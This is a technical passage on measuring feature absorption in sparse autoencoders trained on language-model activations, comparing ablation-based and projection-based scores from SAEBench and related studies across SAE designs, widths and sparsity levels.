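The undercount probably varies with L0, which makes it a bigger problem than if it were the same for every SAE. When more latents fire on each token, they can share a direction in more ways, and fewer tokens will have one dominant latent. Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in sparser SAEs, as the theory predicts, but the single-latent rule could account for part of that difference.

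## Scoring absorption by projection onto the probe direction

The single-latent rule and the restriction to early and middle layers both come from relying on ablation. *SAEBench* avoids them by measuring how much of the probe direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. This needs only the SAE and recorded activations, so it works at any layer where a probe can find the concept. The benchmark's developers also made the change because, when they inspected cases by hand, they often found that the main latent still fired weakly or that several latents together supplied the missing direction. In some SAEs, most absorption took one or both of these forms.

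### The contribution of one latent

Let ŵ be the probe direction scaled to length 1, as before. A latent that fires at fᵢ adds fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. The part of this that lies along the probe direction is the latent's contribution:

contribution of latent i = fᵢ (dᵢ·ŵ).

If the decoder column dᵢ has length 1, the dot product is the column's cosine similarity with the probe. The contribution therefore depends on both how well a latent aligns with the probe and how strongly it fires on the token. The contribution is negative when the column points away from the probe direction.

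Projecting the whole activation onto ŵ gives a·ŵ, the amount of the probe direction that the SAE should account for. It breaks down exactly into

a·ŵ = M + R + (b_dec + ε)·ŵ,

where M is the total contribution of the main latents, R is the total contribution of all other latents, b_dec is the decoder's constant offset and ε is the reconstruction error. Because of the last term, the latents' contributions need not add up to a·ŵ.

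### Three conditions and a ratio

The procedure starts like the ablation test, with a probe for each letter and main latents chosen by the splitting test. A latent can count as absorbing if it is not a main latent, its contribution is positive and its cosine with the probe reaches a set minimum. The researcher may also cap the number of absorbing latents and keep only those with the largest contributions. Let A be their total contribution. A token counts towards absorption if it meets three conditions:

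1. The probe classifies it correctly.
2. M is less than a·ŵ, so the main latents do not account for all of the probe direction.
3. A is at least a set share of a·ŵ.

Its score is then

absorption score = A / (A + M).

A token that the probe classifies correctly but that fails the second or third condition scores 0. The projection-based absorption score is the average over all the probe's correct detections. *SAEBench*'s charts show one minus this average, so that higher is better, as in its other tests. A charted value of 0.9 means an absorption score of 0.1.

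The artificial four-feature model shows how the formula scores partial absorption, since its true parent direction can stand in for the probe. Under full absorption, the parent latent contributes 0 and the child latent 1.00, so the score is 1. Where the parent latent fired at 0.22, the child latent supplied the other 0.78, so the score is 0.78. Where the parent latent fired at 0.67, the score is 0.33, provided the minimum share in the third condition is no higher than 0.33. The ablation test would have applied to only the first of these cases.

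Averaging hides whether absorption is complete on fewer tokens or partial on more. If the probe correctly detects 480 S-tokens, an average of 12.5% could mean that other latents have taken over the feature completely on 60 tokens, or that they supply half of it on 120. The main latent misses an eighth of the tokens in the first case but may fire on all of them in the second.

The test is fairly slow even without ablation. On an NVIDIA RTX 3090, it took about 26 minutes for an SAE of width 16,000 on Gemma 2 2B, plus 33 minutes of setup that can be reused for later SAEs. At that speed, scoring 200 SAEs would take about three and a half days. The benchmark's general k-sparse probing test takes 3 minutes per SAE. Much of the difference probably comes from the splitting test, which trains up to ten sparse probes for every letter.

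### How small overlaps raise the score

In an invented example, a·ŵ is 10 on a token. The main latent contributes 2, and two other latents contribute 5 and 1. Then A = 5 + 1 = 6 and M = 2, so the score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

These three latents supply 8 of the 10. Suppose that fifty more latents, all unrelated to first letters, fire on the token and each contributes 0.04, or 0.4% of the projection. If we count them all as absorbing latents, A rises to 8 and the score to 8/10, or 0.80.

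The formula leaves out negative contributions, so small overlaps cannot cancel. If another fifty latents contributed −0.04 each, the two groups together would add nothing to the reconstruction along ŵ, but the score would still be 0.80.

Small overlaps matter even more when the main latent works properly. Suppose 59 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B fire equally strongly on an S-word. The main latent has a cosine of 0.52 with the probe, like the real S latent, and the other 58 point in random directions. About half of those 58 will have positive cosines, averaging about 0.017, so together they contribute 29 × 0.017, or about 0.48, times the common firing strength. The score is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.52), or 0.48, although no latent has absorbed the feature.

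The second condition prevents some of these errors, because a token scores 0 if the main latent already accounts for all of a·ŵ. But when random overlaps add up to a positive number, a·ŵ exceeds the main latent's contribution and the token passes. If overlaps are the only other influence, this happens on about half of all tokens. Real latents fire at different strengths and their directions are not random, so the calculation only indicates the possible size of the problem. More active latents also produce more overlaps, so unfiltered scores are hard to compare between SAEs with different L0.

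The second condition also creates a sharp cut-off. Suppose a·ŵ is again 10, the main latent contributes 9.9, one other latent contributes 5, and the rest contribute −4.9 in total. The score is 5/14.9, or 0.34. If the main latent contributed 10.1 instead, the score would be 0. A tiny change in an SAE's weights can therefore move tokens across this boundary and change its average score a lot.

### The full-absorption rate

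The benchmark's software also reports a stricter measure, the full-absorption rate. As Dalili and Mahdavi describe it, a token that the probe classifies correctly counts as fully absorbed if

- every main latent is silent, with an activation below 10⁻⁸; and
- the latent with the largest contribution has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe and supplies at least 40% of a·ŵ.

The rate is the number of fully absorbed tokens divided by the number of the probe's correct detections.

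The invented token fails this test because the main latent still fires, even though one latent supplies 5 of the 10, which is enough. If the main latent did not fire and nothing else changed, the token would count as fully absorbed, and its projection-based score would rise from 0.80 to 1.

This rate is the closest projection-based equivalent of the ablation-based rate. Both require the main latents to be silent and use the same minimum cosine, but here the top latent must supply at least 40% of the projection instead of leading by 1.0 in causal effect. A token can therefore count as fully absorbed without one dominant latent, for example if two latents each supply 45% of the projection. In an ablation test, neither might have a clear lead. If three latents each supplied a third, the token would not count as fully absorbed, although its projection-based score could still be 1.

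A results file on Hugging Face lists both measures for every letter. It comes from an April 2025 run of the benchmark on a Matryoshka SAE with a width of about 33,000 at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Letter | Probe's correct detections | Projection-based score | Full-absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2,836 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| L | 1,188 | 0.490 | 0.171 |
| O | 1,075 | 0.842 | 0.586 |
| P | 2,346 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
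| X | 102 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Average of all 26 letters | | 0.226 | 0.133 |

The SAE has a nearly perfect latent for C and hardly a usable one for O, so the average is a poor guide to any one letter. No X token is fully absorbed, so the whole score for X comes from partial or shared absorption. Partial and shared absorption also account for at least 65% of the score for L. A researcher looking only at the full-absorption rate would think that the SAE handles X perfectly and L fairly well.

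The averages in the last row give every letter equal weight, so the 102 X-tokens count as much as the 2,892 S-tokens. Weighting letters by their number of tokens raises the projection-based score slightly, to 0.234, and the full-absorption rate from 0.133 to 0.156. Equal weighting describes a typical letter and token weighting a typical token, so anyone publishing a rate should state which weighting they used.

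### Two published versions of the settings

Published descriptions of the benchmark disagree about which latents count as absorbing.

| Setting for the projection-based score | *SAEBench* | Dalili and Mahdavi |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cosine with the probe | −1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum share of a·ŵ | 0 | 40% |
| Maximum number of absorbing latents | The SAE's width | 3 |

The settings in the first column filter out nothing, because every cosine is at least −1 and the cap equals the total number of latents. Any latent outside the main group therefore counts if its contribution is positive. The second column describes what Dalili and Mahdavi (June 2026) call the benchmark's scoring rule.

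Without the filter, the invented token scores 0.80. If the fifty small contributors have cosines below 0.1, the filter removes them and the score returns to 0.75. But if the latent that contributes 5 fires very strongly with a cosine of only 0.08, the filter removes it too. The remaining absorbing latent supplies 10% of a·ŵ, which is below the 40% minimum, so the token scores 0.

The row for P in the results file shows that the unfiltered settings did not produce these numbers. On a fully absorbed token, M is 0, so the score is A/A = 1 if the token passes the conditions and 0 if it doesn't. Without a filter, every fully absorbed token passes, so the average score can't be lower than the full-absorption rate. It is lower for P, where the file counts 576 fully absorbed tokens but the scores of all 2,346 tokens add up to only about 502. At least 75 fully absorbed tokens must therefore have scored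 0.

The filtered rule makes this possible because a latent with a cosine between 0.025 and 0.1 can make a token fully absorbed but cannot count as an absorbing latent in the projection-based score. Dalili and Mahdavi report the same pattern for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. At an L0 of 60, the average score was 11.6% and the full-absorption rate was 22.0%, so at least 47% of the fully absorbed tokens scored 0.

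The evidence therefore suggests that the filtered rule was the default used for these scores, and that the full-absorption rates used the separate cosine minimum of 0.025. It does not confirm the exact values of 0.1, 40% and three latents, because other filters could produce the same pattern. The results file records the splitting threshold of 0.03 and the minimum probe F1 of 0.6, but none of the settings for absorbing latents. According to the software's PyPI page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, each test has its own file of recommended defaults, and a separate branch of the code reproduces the paper's results. Scores from different versions may therefore differ even when researchers change no settings, so anyone publishing a score should give the code version and all three values.

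Descriptions of the formula vary too. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) uses the benchmark to test whether SAEs still work after some of the language model's weights are removed. It explains the score with an example of ten S-words, in which the main latent catches seven and other latents cover the remaining three, giving an absorption score of 30%. This calculation matches a full-absorption rate if one latent dominates on each missed word. The projection-based score would be 30% only if the seven detected words all scored 0. If other latents supplied a quarter of A + M on each of those seven and no filter removed them, the average would be (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.25)/10, or 47.5%.

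### What the filter gains and loses

A minimum cosine of 0.1 removes almost all chance overlaps in Gemma 2 2B, where fewer than one random direction in a million would reach that cosine with the probe. But this threshold also removes some real absorbing latents, since their cosines can be as low as 0.05. The "short" latent, with a cosine of 0.12, would only just pass.

The 40% minimum also excludes milder partial absorption. In the artificial example where the absorbing latent supplied 33% of the parent's direction, the score drops from 0.33 to 0. If the absorbing latent supplied 41% and the main latent the other 59%, the score would be 0.41. The filtered score therefore mostly reflects tokens on which other latents supply a large part of the parent's direction.

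The same cosine is weaker evidence in a smaller model. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, a third as many as Gemma 2 2B's, so about one random direction in 360 would reach 0.1. In an SAE with 24,576 latents, about 70 would pass by chance. About one random direction in four would reach the 0.025 that full absorption requires. A latent with a cosine this low has to fire very strongly to supply 40% of the projection, which excludes most accidental matches, but the cosine itself is almost no evidence of absorption. A researcher could instead set the minimum at a fixed number of standard deviations of the cosine between random directions, which is 1/√d in d dimensions. The 0.1 threshold is 4.8 standard deviations in Gemma 2 2B and 2.8 in GPT-2 small.

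Because the two measures treat these latents differently, they can show different trends. In Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs, the average score doubled from 11.6% to 23.1% as L0 rose from 60 to 240, while the full-absorption rate fell from 22.0% to 17.8%. One possible reason is that when more latents can fire, main latents are inactive less often but share the probe direction with other latents more often. Claims about how L0 affects absorption therefore have to specify the measure.

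### Errors from the probe direction

The projection method uses the probe direction to compute every number, whereas the ablation test uses it only as a loose filter. An error in the direction therefore directly affects the projection score.

In the earlier example, two concepts always occur together in the probe's training data. If their directions d₁ and d₂ are at right angles, the probe points halfway between them. Suppose the SAE has a correct latent for each concept, and both have an activation of 1. Each latent then contributes 0.71 to the projection, and a·ŵ is 1.41. If the first is the main latent, the score is 0.50, although there is no absorption. The filter does not help, because the second latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the probe and supplies half of the projection. The full-absorption rate would be correct, since the main latent still fires.

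Whatever the activations of all tokens have in common can cause a different error, because the projection a·ŵ leaves out the probe's constant b, which corrects for it. Suppose tokens without an initial S project 6 onto ŵ on average and S-words project 10. Only the difference of 4 is about the letter. A latent that supplies 3.5 of that 4 has absorbed nearly the whole feature, but 3.5 is only 35% of 10, so the token fails the 40% test. To check for this error, a researcher can subtract the average projection of tokens without an initial S from a·ŵ and see whether the results change.

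Even with the right probe direction, a latent's contribution measures what the SAE adds to its reconstruction, not what the model uses. For capitalisation, kubadvorak found that one latent dominated the projection in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for random directions, while ablation showed no absorption on any of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B. At layers where ablation works, running both tests on the same tokens shows how much of the projected absorption affects the model's answers. This check is not available at later layers.

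## What the scores say about different SAEs, and what can distort the comparison

Researchers have run one or the other of these tests on several hundred SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, both the ablation-based rate and the projection-based score show that absorption rises as SAEs get sparser and as they get wider. Not all smaller models follow this pattern. An SAE can also have a low absorption score because its latents are faulty in some other way.

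### Sparsity and width

Chanin and colleagues applied the ablation test to the Gemma Scope SAEs of width 16,000 and 65,000 at layers 0 to 17. The average absorption rate was higher in sparser SAEs and in wider ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. They also trained standard SAEs with an L1 penalty on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the early layers of Llama. They found absorption in these SAEs too, which shows that it is not limited to Gemma or to JumpReLU SAEs, though they trained too few to rank the designs.

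Width matters because a wider SAE has room for more specific latents, each of which can absorb a general one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give an example from a small model trained on children's stories in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

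*SAEBench* provides the most controlled comparison. It compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Their widths were about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and their L0 values ranged from 20 to about 1,000. On Gemma 2 2B, the projection-based score fell as L0 rose. It increased with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. In tests of Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the score kept increasing with width up to a million latents.

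The absorption rate on Gemma fell at high L0 in both tests, and neither test's bias is likely to explain the fall, because the biases are opposite. The single-latent rule in the ablation test may exaggerate the fall, while chance overlaps in the projection test would tend to hide it.

The wide SAEs might be undertrained, but this is probably not the main reason for the width trend. With the same number of training tokens and the same L0, an average latent in the widest SAEs fired only a sixteenth as often during training as one in the narrowest. But when the developers tested 16,000-latent SAEs at several points in training, most of the improvement in many metrics had come by 50 million tokens. An average latent in a 65,000-latent SAE fires as many times in 200 million tokens as one in a 16,000-latent SAE does in 50 million, and training used 500 million.

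Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores on Gemma at the usual L0 values of 40 to 200, and plain ReLU SAEs had the worst. Good reconstruction did not predict low absorption. P-annealing SAEs, which change the form of the sparsity penalty during training, consistently absorbed less than gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. But gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better.

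### How Matryoshka training works against absorption

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only its first m latents each time:

loss = sum over m of ‖a − âₘ‖².

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues set m to 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and have to reconstruct as much of the activation as possible by themselves, which favours general concepts. The last group contributes only to the full reconstruction, so it can specialise.

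The two-feature example shows why this discourages absorption. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one, the first reconstruction of "short" can't use the "short" latent. When the "starts with S" latent fires fully, this reconstruction misses only d₂, and the squared error is 1. When it doesn't fire, the reconstruction also misses d₁, and the squared error is 2.

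For partial absorption of size δ, the error is 1 + δ². With an L1 penalty of weight λ and unit-length columns, a small δ lowers the penalty by about λδ on each occurrence of "short" and raises the error by δ², so the best δ is about λ/2. For λ = 0.02 that is 0.01, whereas an ordinary SAE would go all the way to 1. The Gemma SAEs use BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty, so for them the calculation gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

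It also implies that the protection doesn't apply when both latents are in the same group, because every reconstruction that includes one then includes the other, and absorption brings no extra penalty. The first group holds 2,048 latents, so some latents for common words could end up there with the letter latents.

At layer 12, with a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. Bussmann and colleagues used an early version of SAEBench's test and describe the rate as counting main latents that fail to activate, which is closer to the full-absorption rate than to the average projection-based score. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one main latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70%, compared with 72%) and took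 about 50% longer to train.

Varying the training setup supports the explanation. Using three groups instead of five increased absorption, while using ten reduced it slightly but made reconstruction and interpretability considerably worse. Giving more weight to the full reconstruction, which makes the SAE more like an ordinary one, also increased absorption. If some other detail of the design were responsible, absorption probably would not track the strength of the nested objective.

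The 0.05 figure is for one layer and one L0. Other Matryoshka SAEs can do much worse, as the layer 0 scores in the Hugging Face results file show.

### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general and specific latents but does not record which specific latents belong under which general ones. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues gives each latent a parent or places it at the root of the tree, and a latent with a parent can fire only when that parent fires. If the "short" latent is a child of the "starts with S" latent, then "starts with S" must fire whenever "short" does, so full absorption between the two is impossible.

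Partial absorption is still possible. The gate opens whenever the parent's activation is above zero, so a parent firing at 0.01 would let the child supply nearly all of the shared direction. The Tree SAE discourages this because, like a Matryoshka SAE, it has to reconstruct the activation from its upper layers alone. A latent assigned to a different parent, or to the root, can also absorb the letter, since the gate does not link it to the letter's latent.

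Cao and colleagues compared SAE designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption, and both had less than TopK SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but had more absorption than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs reconstructed better than Matryoshka SAEs but had more latents that never fired.

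The researchers also tested widths of about 6,000 and 49,000, where the Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE at the smaller width and about equally well at the larger one. They increased L0 in proportion to width, from 8 in the narrowest SAEs to 64 in the widest. The two designs can still be compared fairly at each width, but the effect of width can't be separated from the effect of L0.

### Subspace-aware SAEs and a reversal on GPT-2

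Dalili and Mahdavi start from evidence that some features need more than one dimension. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the months form a ring, and no single direction can describe a position on it. An ordinary SAE has to cover the ring with many latents. Their subspace-aware SAE instead groups its decoder columns, six to a group for GPT-2 small, and switches each group on or off as a whole. Several coordinates within one group can then describe where on the ring an activation lies.

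They trained four SAE designs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 decoder columns, and tested them on the first-letter task. Each coordinate of a group counted as a separate latent. The table gives the average projection-based score and then the full-absorption rate, both as percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Design | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 / 22.0 | 21.7 / 22.8 | 23.1 / 17.8 |
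| BatchTopK | 9.1 / 14.8 | 25.3 / 21.4 | 32.4 / 28.1 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 / 19.3 | 37.5 / 35.0 | 52.1 / 46.6 |
| Subspace-aware | 10.7 / 16.3 | 11.3 / 8.7 | 21.5 / 7.8 |

The subspace-aware SAE had the lowest absorption on both measures at an L0 of 120 and 240, while BatchTopK did best at 60. At an L0 of 120, the subspace-aware SAE preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.6% or 99.7% for the others. Part of its advantage in full absorption may come from the grouping itself, because a coordinate can't switch off while the rest of its group is on. The complete inactivity that full absorption requires may therefore be rarer.

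The other rows contradict the results from Gemma. Matryoshka SAEs absorbed the most at an L0 of 120 and 240, and both Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed more as L0 rose. The average score for BatchTopK at an L0 of 120 also fell from 31.7% with 12,288 latents to 14.5% with 49,152, which is not the expected effect of width.

These results also seem to conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on the same model at the same width. The layers and training texts differed, but L0 and the choice of measure may matter more. Cao and colleagues tested L0 only up to 80. At 60, the nearest L0 in the table, the Matryoshka SAE does slightly better than TopK on full absorption but worse on the average score. Its large disadvantage appears only at higher L0.

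An L0 of 240 is also larger relative to the activations of a small model. It equals 31% of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations but 10% of the 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B's. Bussmann and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their result on a chess-playing model with 512 dimensions, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered the board state about as well as other designs at low L0 but did worse above an L0 of about 150.

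SAEBench also found that the patterns in absorption and the other tests that use labelled concepts differed substantially between Pythia-160M and Gemma. On a test that removes a misleading association, such as the one between nursing and gender, from a classifier, Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage with Gemma but none with Pythia. SAEBench's explanation is that small models probably represent spelling, professions and similar concepts less robustly. If so, some of the difference comes from the test concepts and not from the SAEs. Whatever the cause, a ranking of SAE designs on one model needs repeating on another before anyone relies on it there.

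On Mistral-7B, the subspace-aware SAE had an average score of 25.9%, against 66.1% for a published ReLU SAE, and a full-absorption rate of 4.4%, against 17.0%. But the published SAE had twice as many decoder columns and an L0 of 285 instead of 80. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi's own average scores mostly rose with L0, so the difference in L0 could account for part of the gap.

### Low absorption with unreliable latents

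Even when models and widths match, an SAE with a lower absorption score can be worse at detecting the concept. Both absorption measures use only tokens where the concept is present, so neither counts false positives. A latent that fired on every token would never be silent, so its full-absorption rate would be 0, but its precision for an average letter would be about 4%.

Raising L0 can move an SAE some way in this direction. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, latents at high L0 tended to have high recall and low precision. Consider two invented SAEs:

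| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 12% | 3% |
| Recall of the main latent | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Precision of the main latent | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| F1 of the main latent | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The second SAE scores four times better on absorption, but two in five detections are wrong when its latent is used as a detector.

In TopK SAEs, raising L0 by increasing k can also lower the score without changing what the encoder has learned, because it restores some latents that had responded too weakly to be among the top k. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls the loss of such latents rank interference.

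The scores can also mislead when an SAE has no clear main latent for a concept, because the tests still select the best one available, however poor it is. Suppose the probe correctly detects 500 tokens for a letter and the best latent fires on only 100 of them. If a word-specific latent supplies most of the letter direction on each of the other 400 tokens, the full-absorption rate is 80%. That would suggest that a general latent has lost most of its examples, but the SAE may never have had a general latent.

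The same weakness can also make a score too good. If ten latents each supply a tenth of the direction on those 400 tokens, any three of them supply only 30%. That is below the 40% minimum in the filtered projection test, so all 400 tokens score 0. The ablation test would probably find no dominant latent either. Two SAEs that are equally bad at detecting the letter could therefore rank at opposite ends.

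Cao and colleagues guard against this by counting a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. This check is separate from the minimum F1 for the probe, which concerns the language model. If each SAE keeps a different set of letters, however, failing completely on the hardest letters could improve an SAE's average, because those letters are excluded. Reporting how many letters pass, and comparing SAEs only on the letters that pass in all of them, avoids this.

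Low absorption scores for very narrow SAEs also need careful interpretation. If an SAE has no latent for "short", that latent can't absorb the "starts with S" feature, so a low score at a width of 4,000 may reflect a lack of specific latents rather than better general ones.

### Feature hedging

Narrow SAEs are also prone to feature hedging, where one latent mixes correlated features. Hedging affects the general latent in roughly the opposite way to absorption, so it can look like an improvement.

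Suppose an SAE has only one latent, and its inputs are again d₁ with probability 0.20 and d₁ + d₂ with probability 0.05. With no sparsity penalty and no offset, the decoder column with the lowest reconstruction error points along d₁ + 0.24d₂. Including some of d₂ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when d₁ occurs alone and considerably better when both occur. With the matching encoder, the latent fires at 0.97 on d₁ and at 1.20 on d₁ + d₂.

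This latent always fires when the first feature is present, so a test for absorption doesn't detect a problem. But if the second feature sometimes occurs without the first, the latent also fires in those cases, at 0.23, which lowers its precision. In the encoder, absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent latent, whereas hedging adds it.

Matryoshka training makes hedging hard to avoid because its inner groups are narrow SAEs by design. Suppose the first group contains only the general latent and the second adds the specific one. Tilting the general latent's column slightly towards d₂ lowers the error of the first reconstruction in proportion to the tilt. It raises the error of the full reconstruction at most in proportion to the square of the tilt, because the specific latent can correct the reconstruction when both features are present. When the tilt is small, the first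 effect is larger, so some mixing always lowers the combined loss.

*Feature Hedging* attributes hedging to the reconstruction loss and finds it more severe in narrower SAEs. The nested losses that protect a general latent from absorption therefore also push it towards hedging. The difference between absorption rates of 0.05 and 0.49 is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much precision the Matryoshka SAE loses as it gains recall. Measuring the main latents' precision at the same L0 would show this.

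### Checking designs against known features

Researchers can only estimate these errors in a language model because they do not know the true features, but with artificial data they can compare every latent with the feature it should represent.

Bussmann and colleagues built a tree of 20 features in which a child can occur only with its parent, and trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly, though some latents overlapped slightly with other features.

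The comparison was not quite even, because the training details list an automatic sparsity adjustment only for the Matryoshka SAE. This adjustment steered its sparsity towards the true average number of active features, about 1.23. Nobody knows this number for a language model. The experiment shows that nested training can prevent absorption under good conditions, but the better-chosen sparsity could explain part of the difference between the SAEs.

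A badly chosen L0 can have abrupt effects. Dalili and Mahdavi made artificial activations by summing four features at a time from a set of 256, each with 1 to 16 dimensions. They then counted how many latents of a TopK SAE it took to account for 90% of the SAE's contribution to a feature. When they halved L0 from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features jumped from about 32 to 647, and the SAE's explained variance for those features fell from 93% to 47%. The count for four-dimensional features stayed at about 8. This measures splitting, not absorption, but it shows that in a comparison at a single L0, one design may be just above such a threshold and another just below it.

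SynthSAEBench applies the same idea on a larger scale, with thousands of features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. Researchers can use it, without a probe or human labels, to check whether a new SAE design avoids the trade-off between precision and recall that all five tested designs showed.

An SAE that does well on artificial data may still do poorly on a language model. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Matching Pursuit SAE recovered an artificial hierarchy that a Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct. In their own tests on GPT-2, the Matching Pursuit SAE showed more absorption than any other design. Artificial tests can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, but their rankings depend on how closely the artificial features resemble real ones.

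### What a fair comparison reports

SAEBench recommends training several SAEs of each design at L0 values from 20 to 200, with baselines trained in the same way. Plotting absorption against L0 then shows whether a new design absorbs less at the same sparsity or only because its L0 is different. Averages over a range of L0 are less reliable because researchers can't set L0 exactly for designs that control sparsity through a penalty. Two averages over the range from 40 to 200 may therefore cover different values. For this reason, SAEBench warns against comparing designs using its own chart of scores by SAE width, which averages over L0.

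Comparing designs also requires several training runs of each. Dalili and Mahdavi's scores for first letters on GPT-2 typically have standard deviations of 1 to 4 percentage points, and a few are higher. At an L0 of 120, TopK and BatchTopK averaged 21.7% and 25.3%, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.3 points. With three seeds each, that difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, which is too small to rank the two designs. Both lead the Matryoshka SAE in the same column much more clearly.

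Even these figures may understate the variation. The published SAE for Mistral-7B is a single trained network, so its standard deviation of 1.8 points must come from repeating the evaluation, for example with a new probe or a new selection of words. If the seeds for GPT-2 also changed only the evaluation, the GPT-2 figures don't include differences between training runs.

If separate training runs vary by 3 points, comparing two designs with three runs each can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. With ten runs each, it can detect differences of about 3 points. Training that many wide SAEs takes a lot of compute, but a study can repeat the runs at one or two L0 values to estimate the variation and train once at each of the others.

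The absorption rate should appear beside the main latents' precision and recall and the probe's scores on the same tokens. Precision shows which latents avoid absorption by firing too often, including hedged ones. Recall shows how many misses absorption could explain. The number of main latents per letter also matters because an SAE that needs three latents for a letter is harder to use than an SAE that needs only one, even if their absorption rates are equal.

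Finally, researchers should report results for each letter and say which absorption measure they used, since the two measures can move in opposite directions as L0 changes.

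## Other concepts, and detection without labels

Nearly all of these absorption rates are for first-letter features. Developers who use latents to flag unwanted behavior care about other concepts, such as deception, and a metric that works for spelling may not work for those. The few researchers who have tested other concepts found different amounts of absorption and, in one case, a different ranking of SAE designs.

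Measuring absorption for a new concept requires labels, a good probe, and a concept that one latent could detect. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a single latent in a ReLU SAE can fire on exactly the examples of a concept only if a flat boundary separates them from all other inputs. Training a linear probe searches for such a boundary. If a well-trained probe can't separate the examples, no single latent can either, and the best latent will miss some of them whether or not the SAE absorbs anything.

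### Capitalised words

The disagreement between the two tests on capitalisation, mentioned earlier, comes from an audit by Jakub Dvořák, who blogs as kubadvorak. To check the setup, Dvořák first measured first-letter absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs of width 16,000 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The rate averaged 0.032 and followed the usual pattern, falling from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The curve for last letters had the same shape, with somewhat higher rates at medium and high L0. Absorption is therefore not limited to first letters, though last letters are also a spelling concept.

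The main test used capitalisation, which code can label exactly. Capitalisation also fits the theory of absorption, because "London" nearly always has a capital and a latent for London could therefore absorb the capitalisation direction. The projection test counted a token when one latent outside the main group dominated the contributions along the probe direction. The dominance ratio was 3, which presumably means the top latent had to contribute at least three times as much as the next.

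For capitalisation, this test gave a rate of 0.12, or about 16 of 130 tokens, compared with 0.53 for first letters. Random directions, used as a control for latents that dominate by accident, gave 0.03. The 95% confidence intervals for capitalisation (0.077 to 0.191) and random directions (0.014 to 0.081) barely overlap. If the two samples are independent, the rates differ by about 2.8 standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

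But random directions are a lenient comparison. A probe for capital letters may also respond to names, since most names are capitalized. A latent for London could then contribute along the probe direction just because it represents a name. A random direction has no such associations, so a probe for some other common property of words would be a stricter control.

The ablation test found no absorption among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in Gemma 2 9B. With samples of this size, true rates above about 0.4% in the 2B model and 1.1% in the 9B model are unlikely.

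Dvořák found evidence against two simple explanations for the zeros. The first is that ablation no longer works at that layer, but in Gemma 2 9B the same test at the same layer and L0 gave an absorption rate of 0.045 for first letters. The second is that the model can't do the task, but Gemma 2 9B judged capitalisation correctly 91% of the time. When Dvořák lowered its first-letter accuracy to about the same level, by giving it fewer or misleading examples, first-letter absorption was still between 0.017 and 0.035.

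These controls rule out a broken test, but the test could still be insensitive to capitalisation. Attention might copy capitalisation away from the word's position at an earlier layer than it copies the first letter, and a control based on first letters wouldn't reveal this. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how strongly the model prefers its answer. A model can be right 91% of the time with a preference of half a logit, in which case ablating a single latent is unlikely to produce a lead of 1.0.

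### Why the two tests might disagree

Dvořák concludes that the projection test over-reports absorption for this property. On that reading, the flagged latents have some geometric overlap with the probe direction, but the model doesn't depend on them to judge capitalisation. The flagged share is small and not far above the random level, which fits this interpretation.

The ablation test may instead be missing real absorption. Dvořák suspects that an SAE with 16,000 latents spreads capitalisation over several of them, as in feature hedging. The single-latent rule would then miss the absorption, although a person using the main latent as a detector would still get the wrong answer when it does not fire. This can't fully explain the 16 flagged tokens, because one latent did dominate the projection on those tokens.

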